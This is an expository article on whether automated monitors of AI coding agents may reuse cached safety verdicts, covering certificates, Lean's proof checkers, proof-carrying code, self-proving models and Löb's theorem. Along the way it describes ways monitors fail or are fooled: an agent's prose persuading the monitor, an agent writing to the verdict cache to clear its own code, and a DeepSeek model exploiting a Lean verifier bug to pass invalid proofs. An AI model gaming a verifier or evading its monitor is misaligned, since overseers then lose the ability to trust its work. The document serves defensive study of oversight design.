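# When an automated overseer may rely on its own stored verdicts and proofs

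## What an automated overseer stores and why it reuses it

An automated overseer is a program or AI model that judges whether another system, or something that system does, is safe. Its subject is the thing it judges, such as a command, a piece of code, or sometimes a whole model. Its verdict is its conclusion, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Some overseers apply handwritten rules. Others, called learned overseers, acquire their judgment through training, and many of those in use today are language models.

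Judging takes time and money, so an overseer may keep a cache, a store of earlier verdicts that it looks up instead of judging the same thing again. Other software has long done this. For instance, a program that checks mathematical proofs can keep a proof it has accepted and check it again whenever somebody doubts the result. A language model makes mistakes and usually cannot prove that its verdict is right, so there is less reason to rely on its old verdicts. Whether it may do so anyway now matters in practice, because such models decide what other AI systems are allowed to do.

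### Monitors that judge the actions of AI agents

The clearest current examples oversee coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that decides in the user's place. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and either lets the action run or blocks it. Harmless operations such as reading a file skip this step. Every other action gets a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower judgment with written-out reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick judgment alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together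 blocked 0.4%. But the full procedure also missed more cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. On 52 real cases of this kind, it missed 17%, while the quick judgment alone missed 6.6%.

People do worse than the monitor at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests. They were not working on their own projects, so the result is weak evidence of how well an engineer who reads every command with care would do. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

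OpenAI has a similar monitor, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and the monitor judges only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven.

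A monitor of this kind sits in the agent's path, and the agent waits for it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 1.57 seconds per review for its monitor of the same name, a language model that reviews each step of an agent's work. The agent itself needed 3.75 seconds per step, so the monitor made each step about 42% longer. Cost also grows with the length of the session. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, puts a typical long session at more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for. A monitor that rereads the whole session at every step incurs that charge every time. Yang's own monitor uses no tokens when an identical request comes back, because it returns its old verdict. There is also a lot to judge, since coding agents already produce more code than people can thoroughly check (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying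 Code at Scale*).

Consistency is another reason to store verdicts. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a programmer's change passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday with nothing altered, the programmer will want to know why. Reusing a stored verdict prevents this variation, but it also repeats the verdict when it is wrong.

### A code change that comes back

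Suppose a coding agent proposes a change that lets users of a web application upload compressed folders. The new code uses a dependency, a library that other people wrote and maintain, to unpack each upload. A monitor reads the change and clears it, but the team puts the work aside. A week later the agent proposes exactly the same change, but the project now uses a newer version of the library.

The monitor's cache holds a verdict of "safe" for this change. The new version of the library may only be faster, or it may no longer reject archives whose file names point outside the upload folder, which would let an attacker overwrite files on the server. The agent's code looks the same in both cases. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) covers when an earlier approval may stand in for a new one in a closely related case, where an agent's code change needs approval before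 it goes into the main version of a project.

### Bare verdicts, reasons and certificates

How the monitor can use its old clearance depends on what it stored. At minimum, it can store the verdict alone. Llama Guard 3, a small safety model that *SAFETY SENTRY* used for comparison, takes only 0.15 seconds per step and produces three tokens on average, enough only for "safe" or "unsafe". Such a verdict is quick to produce and takes little space to store, but in the code-change case it doesn't show whether the library affected the decision.

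People store bare verdicts as well. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some had written standing rules that let any Python program run. They probably had one harmless script in mind, but such a rule covers every Python script the agent writes. Auto mode sets aside rules this broad.

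An overseer can also store the verdict with its reasons. *SAFETY SENTRY* produces an average of 78 tokens per step for the decision, an explanation and, where needed, a question for the user. If the monitor had stored "safe, because the library rejects file names that point outside the upload folder", anyone handling the second request would know what to check in the new version. But a model wrote the explanation, so it may leave out the fact that mattered, and the verdict may not follow from it.

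Stored reasons can also mislead the next judge. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before its monitor judges an action, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. When the engineers left that prose in, along with the output of the agent's tools, the monitor did worse on their test cases of overstepping. An overseer's old explanation is presumably less slanted than an agent's defense of its own action, but it is still an argument for one answer, and the next judge reads it before looking at the facts.

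A certificate is a different sort of evidence, one that lets a simple program confirm the verdict without trusting whoever produced it. The idea comes from work on certifying algorithms, which McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define as algorithms that deliver, with each output, an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that output. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, give a small example. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to believe it. A certifying program that answers yes also provides a colouring, which can be checked one link at a time. If it answers no, it provides a closed loop with an odd number of points, which proves the answer because two colours cannot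 alternate all the way around such a loop.

The program that finds the colouring may be long and full of errors. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* says that only the checker needs to be examined carefully, and that it can be simple enough for people to prove it correct. For the code change, a certificate might be a proof that the upload code, with the old version of the library, never writes outside its folder. A week later, a checker could test that proof against the new version. If the proof fails, the old certificate no longer shows that the change is safe, though it may still be.

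### Proofs and the programs that check them

A proof leads from stated assumptions to a claim by steps that each follow a fixed rule. When people write every step in a formal language, a computer can check them all. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write such proofs and checks them. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language.

Most of a proof assistant is large, complicated code for finding proofs. Lean therefore leaves the final decision to a kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs. A bug in the search code can waste a user's time but cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still has to check whatever the search produces. Lean also writes accepted proofs to disk, and its manual explains how to run them through the kernel again.

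A kernel's most important property is soundness, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still reject a true claim, for instance when the proof has a gap. Soundness also depends on things outside the kernel's code. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, lists what a user has to trust, from Lean's logic down to the operating system and the hardware. A verdict's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to deserve belief. Human approvals have a very different trusted base. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, it has four parts, including the service that records approvals and the only component that holds the credential for the final action. An attacker who controls any of the four defeats the guarantee. The trusted base of a learned overseer includes the whole model, which nobody can inspect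 line by line as they can a kernel.

AI-written code can sometimes come with a proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and many safety verdicts have none. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to permission. "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) does not obviously allow the agent to overwrite the project's history, and no kernel can determine what the user meant. Learned overseers can therefore store a verdict and reasons, but no certificate, for much of what they judge.

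### Why the two errors differ

A wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks an action that somebody wanted. In auto mode, this causes one retry, and the agent, which receives the reason for the block, usually finds another route. A Codex user can open a list of recent denials and approve one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* limits that approval to a single retry of that exact action, and the monitor judges the retry with the approval as added context. The person who wanted the action has good reason to complain, which gives the operator a chance to correct the stored verdict.

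A wrong block does not always draw a complaint. In OpenAI's snapshot of seven denials, the agent continued by a safer path after four and asked the user a question after three. If one of those four denials was a mistake, quite possibly nobody learned of it. Wrong blocks can also do harm when there are many of them. Trębacz and colleagues describe how users who tire of interruptions switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Even so, a wrong "unsafe" verdict in the cache mostly causes detours, which people can see.

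A false clearance, a "safe" verdict on an unsafe subject, lets the action run, so nobody has an immediate reason to complain. The harm may appear months later and far from the monitor, if it appears at all, and meanwhile the cache returns the same "safe" verdict to every matching request. People complain about wrong "unsafe" verdicts and get them removed, so the errors left in an old cache will tend to be dangerous false clearances.

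Storing a verdict makes an overseer more likely to miss a repeated danger every time. Suppose the miss rate is 17%, as in Anthropic's test, and the same dangerous change comes up ten times. An overseer that judges afresh each time, with independent errors, misses all ten with probability 0.17¹⁰, or about two in a hundred million. If it stores and reuses its first verdict, that probability is 0.17. The average number of misses is 1.7 either way, but the cache removes nine chances to catch the problem, and a single catch might have led somebody to look into the earlier clearances. Fresh judgments by one model are surely not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but in the same direction.

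Ordinary software has the same weakness. The test command of the programming language Go (2011) stores only successful results, so it reruns a test that failed by accident but reuses a mistaken pass. In one bug report, a user changed the conditions so that a test should have failed, but the command kept reporting the cached success.

### What to settle before reusing a verdict

The monitor in the code-change case has a stored verdict of "safe" and a new request that looks the same as the one it judged. Whether it may reuse the verdict depends on several questions.

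- Can anyone check the verdict again? With a certificate, a simple program can. With a bare "safe", the only check is to judge the change afresh, which is the cost that the cache was there to avoid.
- Is the verdict about the same thing? A cache files each verdict under a key, a description of the subject. If the key covers only the text of the change, the old and new library versions look identical. Bindschaedler and colleagues call a match safe only if the key contains every input relevant to the decision, or if some other check covers what the key omits.
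- Does it still hold? The library update may call for invalidation, the withdrawal of a stored verdict because something it depended on has changed.
- Was the checker sound when it gave the verdict? A flaw that comes to light today casts doubt on what the same checker accepted last week.
- Is the record authentic? That takes provenance, a record of which overseer gave the verdict, on what input, under which rules and when. Without protection for that record, an agent that can write to the cache can clear its own code.
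- How often may reuse be wrong? An operator who accepts some mistakes needs an error budget, the largest share of all requests that may receive a wrong reused answer. Since false clearances rarely announce themselves, the operator also needs audits, fresh judgments of randomly chosen cases that the cache would have answered.

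## Stored proofs that can be checked again

A program that has proved a theorem can store the theorem alone or with its proof. Proof assistants have worked in both ways since the 1970s. The choice determines what someone can do if they later doubt a stored theorem.

### Keeping the theorem and discarding the proof

Discarding proofs began as a way to save memory. In 1972 Robin Milner and his colleagues at Stanford wrote a proof checker called LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that it built a data structure for every proof, so memory limited how long a proof could be. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973, and the successor he designed there carried out each step of a proof but stored only the theorems. Gordon compares this to a lecturer rubbing out the early parts of a proof on a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

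With the proof gone, something else has to stop a program from calling any sentence it likes a theorem. Milner used the type system of a programming language, ML, which he designed for the purpose. A type is a category of values, such as numbers or text, and a type checker rejects programs that mix the categories up. In Milner's design "theorem" is a protected type:

1. The system starts with a few values of this type, the axioms.
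2. It has a fixed set of functions that produce new theorems, one for each rule of inference. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If the inputs don't fit the rule, it returns nothing.
3. No other code can create a theorem. A program that tries to pass off the plain text "B" as one fails the type check.

In the LCF design, every theorem in the running program must have been derived from the axioms using the rules. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, credit this design with ensuring soundness and removing the need to store proofs.

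The drawback is that the theorem contains no evidence. Anyone who doubts it has to run the proving program again, which relies on the same rules, and those rules can be wrong. Gordon reports that the rules for introducing new definitions in HOL, a descendant of LCF, seemed obviously correct until two users independently noticed that they were unsound. A theorem made with the faulty rules looks exactly like one made with sound rules. The protection also applies only inside the running program. Once a theorem is saved to a file, anyone with access to the file can change it.

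A monitor's "safe" verdict, stored without supporting evidence, is much like one of Milner's theorems. An operator can copy part of his design by letting only the monitor write to the cache. But Milner's theorems can be trusted because each rule derives only true statements from true statements, and a language model's judgment has no such guarantee.

### Keeping the proof for an independent checker

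A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began building a system for machine-checked mathematics in the late 1960s. Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) both meet it.

Peano Lab's teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes search code that writes out its proof as ordinary data, which people can print, store and check again later. They can also test the checker by damaging a proof on purpose and seeing whether it detects the damage, which a verdict alone doesn't allow. *Proof verifier design*, a post on the Rocq forum, goes further and proposes making the kernel a separate program. It argues that this would make the kernel easier to audit, because kernels often sit deep inside a larger tool and have subtle back doors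 for speed. Several separate kernels could also check each other's results, according to the post.

Keeping the proof lets a doubter check it with a different checker, whereas someone who has only the theorem must find the proof again. It doesn't make the checker correct, as the soundness bugs found in Lean in 2026 showed.

### A small certificate in full

Some of the simplest certificates come from SAT solvers, which engineers use to look for faults in chips and software. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false statements and decides whether any combination of truth values satisfies them all. If one does, the solver outputs it, and checking it is easy. If none does, many solvers can output a refutation, a series of small steps that ends in a contradiction.

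The code change that unpacks uploaded archives can serve as an example. The claim is that unpacking a file never writes outside the upload folder. Four statements are enough for a simplified version:

- W: unpacking the file writes outside the folder.
- D: the file's name points outside the folder.
- L: the file is a link that leads outside the folder.
- R: the library rejects the file.

The solver gets four facts about the program and the assumption that W is true. If these five statements contradict each other, W is impossible.

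| Line | Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not W, or D, or L | Writing outside takes such a name or such a link |
| 2 | not D, or R | The library rejects such names |
| 3 | not L, or R | The library rejects such links |
| 4 | not R, or not W | The program writes nothing from a rejected file |
| 5 | W | The assumption to refute |
| 6 | not W, or L, or R | Lines 1 and 2, removing D |
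| 7 | not W, or R | Lines 6 and 3, removing L |
| 8 | not W | Lines 7 and 4, removing R |
| 9 | (nothing left) | Lines 8 and 5, removing W |

Lines 6 to 9 all use one rule, called resolution. When one line contains a statement and another contains its opposite, the rule removes both and joins whatever remains. Line 6 shows why this is valid. If D is true, line 2 leaves only R. If D is false, line 1 leaves "not W, or L". Either way, "not W, or L, or R" holds. Line 9 has nothing left that could make it true, so the first five lines cannot all be true.

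To check the refutation, a program looks up the two lines that each new line cites, removes the named statement and compares the result with the new line. That takes four comparisons here, and a programmer could write the checker in an afternoon. Finding a refutation is harder because the solver has to work out which lines to combine. Four statements have 16 combinations of truth values, but a hundred have about 10³⁰. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but no known method is fast on every problem.

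A proof can be easy to check and still be long. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard theoretical model, in which finding a certificate may take exponential time but checking it takes only polynomial time. Certificates in that model must be short. A satisfying combination is always short, but a refutation may not be. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, and their refutation took up about 200 terabytes.

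Suppose the team updates the library, and the new version no longer rejects links. Line 3 is then missing from the facts about the program, so the check fails at line 7, which cites line 3. Nobody has to repeat the search to learn that the old proof no longer holds, and the failure shows which fact the old verdict needed.

The checker takes lines 1 to 4 as given, though. If somebody wrote line 3 from memory and the library never rejected links, the refutation would still pass as a correct proof, but it wouldn't describe the real program.

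### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) deals with this problem by having the recipient derive the facts from the code. The method is meant to let a computer run a stranger's program at full speed without risking damage. The procedure has four steps.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may touch only the memory assigned to them.
2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
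3. The recipient runs a small tool over the program, which works out a logical statement. If that statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The recipient checks that the supplied proof proves exactly this statement, and then runs the program.

The supplier does the hard part, finding the proof, and the recipient doesn't need to know who the supplier is. Tampering with the program doesn't help an attacker. It usually changes the statement in step 3, so the old proof no longer proves it. If the old proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy.

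Rechecking stored proofs is a large advantage for a cache, because a lookup may return the wrong entry. If that entry is only a verdict of "safe", it clears code that nobody has judged. With a certificate of Necula's kind, the recipient checks the proof against the code about to run and rejects the mismatch. The recipient must still trust the tool in step 3, the proof checker and the policy, which may omit something important.

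### How Lean's users check stored proofs

Lean is an everyday example. When Lean compiles a file, it stores the accepted definitions, theorems and proofs in a compiled .olean file. Files that import those theorems load the compiled version, so Lean doesn't have to recheck the proofs each time. The .olean files are a cache of verdicts with the proofs attached. Lean's manual describes four levels of checking, each requiring less trust in these files than the last.

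| Check | What it establishes | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof | Everything the file imports |
| Axiom listing | No missing proofs or extra assumptions, including in the imports | That the stored theorems passed the kernel |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel again | That the .olean files are well formed, and that the theorem says what it appears to say |
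| comparator | The theorem matches a trusted statement, and an exported copy of its proof passes the kernel | The trusted statement and everything it imports |

The check marks are enough for everyday work, but they don't show whether an imported theorem has a complete proof. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and a theorem that depends on an unfinished one still gets its marks. The axiom listing reveals the gap, because Lean treats the missing proof as an extra assumption. Neither check would catch a theorem that code had added to the stored file without sending it to the kernel. lean4checker would, because it runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. It can recheck everything, or save time by skipping modules assumed to be correct.

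Rechecking a proof doesn't show that the theorem means what the reader thinks it means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Under that reading, the theorem is true and its proof is correct. The proof passed the ordinary build, the axiom listing and lean4checker, and Lean displayed the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

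comparator closes this gap. The user first writes a file, called the challenge, that contains the theorem's statement without a proof. Somebody else, possibly an AI system, supplies a solution. comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox and then checks that its statement matches the challenge, including every definition the statement uses. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs it through the kernel.

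comparator itself avoids loading .olean files. Lean reads such a file by copying it straight into memory and following the memory addresses written in it, so a specially crafted file could take over the program that loads it. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, treats this as a possible point of attack. A separate program in a sandbox therefore opens the file and writes its contents out in a plain format, and comparator reads only that. In the online discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, explains that a malicious file could at worst corrupt the exporting program, which can send data to comparator but cannot change its answer.

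The documentation allows users to rely on one kind of stored result, a compiled copy of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib is large, and most users download a compiled copy instead of building it themselves. They may rely on the copy if they trust that nobody has altered it, for example by changing a definition. If the copy contains a false theorem, the kernel should reject it when checking its proof. But rechecking doesn't protect against a changed definition, because the change would presumably affect both the challenge and the solution, and the two would still match.

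Users also asked whether comparator could store its own verdict on Mathlib and skip that work the next time. In the discussion with Rute, Böving said that checking one recent proof had taken 20 seconds on a single processor core, even with a downloaded copy of Mathlib. That is fine for a final decision but slow for training an AI system, when expensive hardware sits idle until the check finishes. He described a shortcut that treats theorems from a trusted library as axioms and ignores their proofs. But he didn't want it in the official tool, because "comparator accepted this" would no longer mean one thing. Another participant, Niels Voss, asked that any faster version get a different name so that nobody could mistake its verdicts for those of the full check. A monitor with a quick mode and a thorough mode has the same problem. If its cache doesn't record which mode gave each verdict, users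 have to treat every verdict as if it came from the quick mode.

Faster checkers give an operator less reason to rely on last week's pass, and little reason once a full recheck takes only a minute. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented an independent checker that could handle all of Mathlib but ran 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own. In November 2026 Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, listed about 34 minutes of processor time for the official kernel to check Mathlib and 63 seconds for the fastest entry.

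Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking them using comparator with several independent kernels. Even then, the user relies on Lean's logic, the sandbox and the wording of the challenge. The tool also cannot check proofs that depend on running compiled code.

### Why a written reason is not a certificate

The monitor could have stored a reason with its old clearance, namely that the library rejects file names pointing outside the upload folder. This reason looks like a proof, but there is no simple program that accepts such texts only when their conclusions are true.

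Parts of the text may be testable. A program could give the new library an archive with a bad file name and check whether the library rejects it. But this tests only one archive, and it doesn't show that file names were the only danger. In the worked example, links were also a danger, which the monitor's reason leaves out. A resolution checker would have stopped at the missing line, but an English sentence contains nothing to mark where a line is missing.

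The obvious substitute is to have a second language model read the reason and decide whether it holds up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests this arrangement, warns that the guarantees of a proof system don't automatically carry over. A model working near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones. The paper therefore measures whether the procedure separates reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice, without claiming formal soundness. Such a check can be useful, but it adds the second model, and everything that might mislead it, to the trusted base.

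Training the second model to check arguments helps only to a degree. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves limits on how often such a verifier will reject valid reasoning about problems drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. But an attacker who wants dangerous code cleared can look for a problem unlike those examples.

### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

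Another approach keeps the verifier simple and trains the model to satisfy it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a model "self-proving" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of problem and prove that it works.

The guarantee has two parts. The verifier's soundness holds in the worst case. For every input and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most *s*, a small number called the soundness error, no matter which model is answering, even one trained to fool the verifier. The model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average. On inputs drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least *β*, so the model is right with probability at least *β* −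 *s*. More usefully for an overseer, each accepted answer comes with its own evidence, whereas a model's average accuracy gives no assurance about any particular answer.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit and colleagues, describes a language model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof can be very short. For example, 12 is the greatest common divisor of 36 and 84 because it divides both and 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. Any number that divides both 36 and 84 must also divide the right-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12. Papernotes' summary of the paper reports that with the best training method, the verifier accepted 96% of the model's answers.

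The design handles the other 4% well. When the model is wrong, or is right but can't prove it, the verifier rejects the answer, so a weak model leaves many answers unproved but gets hardly any false ones accepted. A monitor built this way would send the unproved cases to a person or to a slower check, and its cache would fill up with false clearances only if the verifier were unsound.

Such models can learn by imitating records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Alternatively, the model generates its own exchanges with the verifier, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues note that AI developers have since widely adopted this second method under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But a model can be trained against a verifier and then deployed without one, in which case its users get a better model but no proofs. Training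 can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the verifier. The discussion that Rute opened was about a model from the AI company DeepSeek that had found a bug that let it get invalid Lean proofs accepted.

Later work has extended the approach to harder problems. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) has language-model agents prove claims to verifiers that send them random questions. For six families of tasks, the soundness error, which is the chance that a false claim passes in a single attempt, is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million. An agent that could try a false claim a million times, with fresh questions each time, might still have up to a 12% chance of succeeding at least once, so an overseer should limit the number of attempts.

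Proofs by question and answer are also awkward to store. They work because the prover can't predict the questions. A saved record shows that the answers fit the questions, but not that the questions were random. A forger could have written the answers first and chosen questions to suit them. The overseer can therefore trust the record only if it trusts the process that made it, as with Milner's theorems. To check the claim again, it has to put new questions to the prover, which must still be available. The divisor proof, by contrast, is a single message that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers have found ways to turn many question-and-answer proofs into single messages too, by computing the questions with a public procedure that the prover can't steer.

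### Which safety claims have such a verifier

A verifier needs an exact claim. "This code never writes outside its folder" qualifies once somebody has defined the programming language and the folder precisely. Many claims about systems with a limited number of states, such as a locking mechanism or a communication protocol, also qualify. Engineers check these claims with model checkers, which are programs that work through every state a system can reach. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that proves its results to a verifier interactively.

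A second group of provable claims concerns how a program computed a result. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service for reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems during training. The service returns each score with a cryptographic proof that it came from a particular model with particular weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims at tests that need less computation and would expose a provider who secretly used a different model. An overseer could store such a proof with each verdict to stop anyone from forging a "safe" verdict. The proof wouldn't make the verdict more likely to be right, because a mistaken verdict gets an equally valid proof.

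Many safety claims depend on human judgment, which no program can compute. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study what can still be proved in such cases. Their example is a long contract in which people must judge every passage. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers questions but can't be inspected, and ask whether an AI system can prove the overall result while the verifier consults people only a few times. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general, because the verifier has to check every answer if the result can depend on all of them.

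Chen and colleagues show that it becomes possible when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share *ε* of the answers changes. The verifier can then spot-check, needing on the order of 1/*ε* answers in their most efficient protocol for this case. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer doesn't mean much.

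Safety verdicts often depend on a single answer. Suppose a code change has 1,000 parts and is safe only if every part is. Changing one judgment from "fine" to "dangerous" reverses the verdict, so *ε* has to be below one in a thousand. The verifier then needs about 1,000 answers, as many as it would need to judge every part directly. Asking several people about each part and taking the majority, as the paper suggests for noisy judgments, doesn't reduce this number, because the verdict still depends on the few answers about one part. The method is better suited to claims about overall quality, such as whether most of a document is accurate.

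When a verdict mixes exact claims with judgments, an overseer can store the two separately. For the archive code, one entry would hold the proof that the program writes only inside the upload folder, and another would hold the monitor's opinion that the user asked for this feature. The opinion doesn't depend on the library, so when the library is updated, the overseer only has to recheck the proof.

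## Whether a reasoner can accept what it remembers proving

An overseer that kept its proof that the upload code never writes outside its folder can check that proof again. If it kept only the log entry "I proved this", it must infer that the claim is true from the fact that it proved it. A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove cannot justify that inference in general, even if the library hasn't changed and nobody has tampered with the log.

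Abram Demski calls this the Notebook Problem in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. An agent that is short of storage proves a difficult statement and writes the statement in a notebook. When the question comes up again a week later, the agent reads its note and concludes that it must have proved the statement, so a proof exists. But it can't conclude that the statement is true.

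### The step from "provable" to "true"

The missing step, from a statement having a proof to the statement being true, is valid only if the proof system is sound. The step is less trivial than it looks to most people, because here the agent would have to prove the soundness of the system it reasons in.

Let T be that system, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs in T are texts, and numbers can encode texts, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". The agent has □P from the note. To conclude P, it also needs □P → P, which means "if P is provable in T, then P".

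An agent that still has the proof needs to assume much less. For any particular text p, T can prove "if p is a proof of P, then P". If p is a proof of P, T can derive P by the same steps. If it isn't, a finite check shows this, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But □P means only that some text is a proof of P, and no finite check covers every text.

Keeping the proof therefore solves the problem, but the reasoner has to store it and check it again. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how strange this requirement can be. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved a certain sentence. The machine knows that the assistant works correctly, and so knows how the check will end, but it must still fetch the proof and check it line by line. Sometimes the check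 is impossible because the proof is astronomically long, even though the proof that it exists is short.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So T can establish the step from "provable" to "true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument uses three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

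- **Necessitation:** if T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite text, and T can verify it by calculation.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
- **Introspection:** T proves □P → □□P. T can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, which means roughly "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's method for building such sentences gives an L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.

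| Line | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | The theorem's assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | The choice of L |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Distribution, applied to the right side of line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 1 |
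| 9 | L | Line 8 is equivalent to L |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

This applies to any sentence P, including "0 = 1". If T is consistent, it doesn't prove "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it doesn't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, but an inconsistent T can, because it proves everything. So a system's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence that it is sound.

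The same problem arises in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. These logics contain the three conditions, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "provable". Many also have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. That axiom gives line 1 of the derivation for every P, so the derivation proves every P, true or false. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

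### Agents that approve their successors

An agent has the same problem when it relies on proofs that another agent will find later. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the 2013 paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled self-modifying AI as a series of agents, each of which approves building another much like itself. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it has to infer from this that whatever the successor does is safe, and Löb's theorem prevents that inference.

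An agent could avoid the problem by working out all its successor's actions in advance, but to do this for a smarter successor it would already have to be as smart, so it has to reason about that successor in general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call such reasoning Vingean reflection in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but use proofs as the best formal model available at the time.

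The obvious repair is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one in T₃, and so on until the chain ends at T₀. A notebook reverses the order, since the agent that reads a note must use a stronger system than the agent that wrote it. The reader therefore has to adopt a new assumption every time it wants to rely on notes that themselves relied on older ones.

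Mathematicians can also construct an endless descending series of systems. *Vingean Reflection* describes one such design, Marcello's Waterfall, and its flaw. An agent with this design believes that a later version of itself will achieve the goal, so it is willing to put the work off. Each later version reasons the same way, so no version ever does the work.

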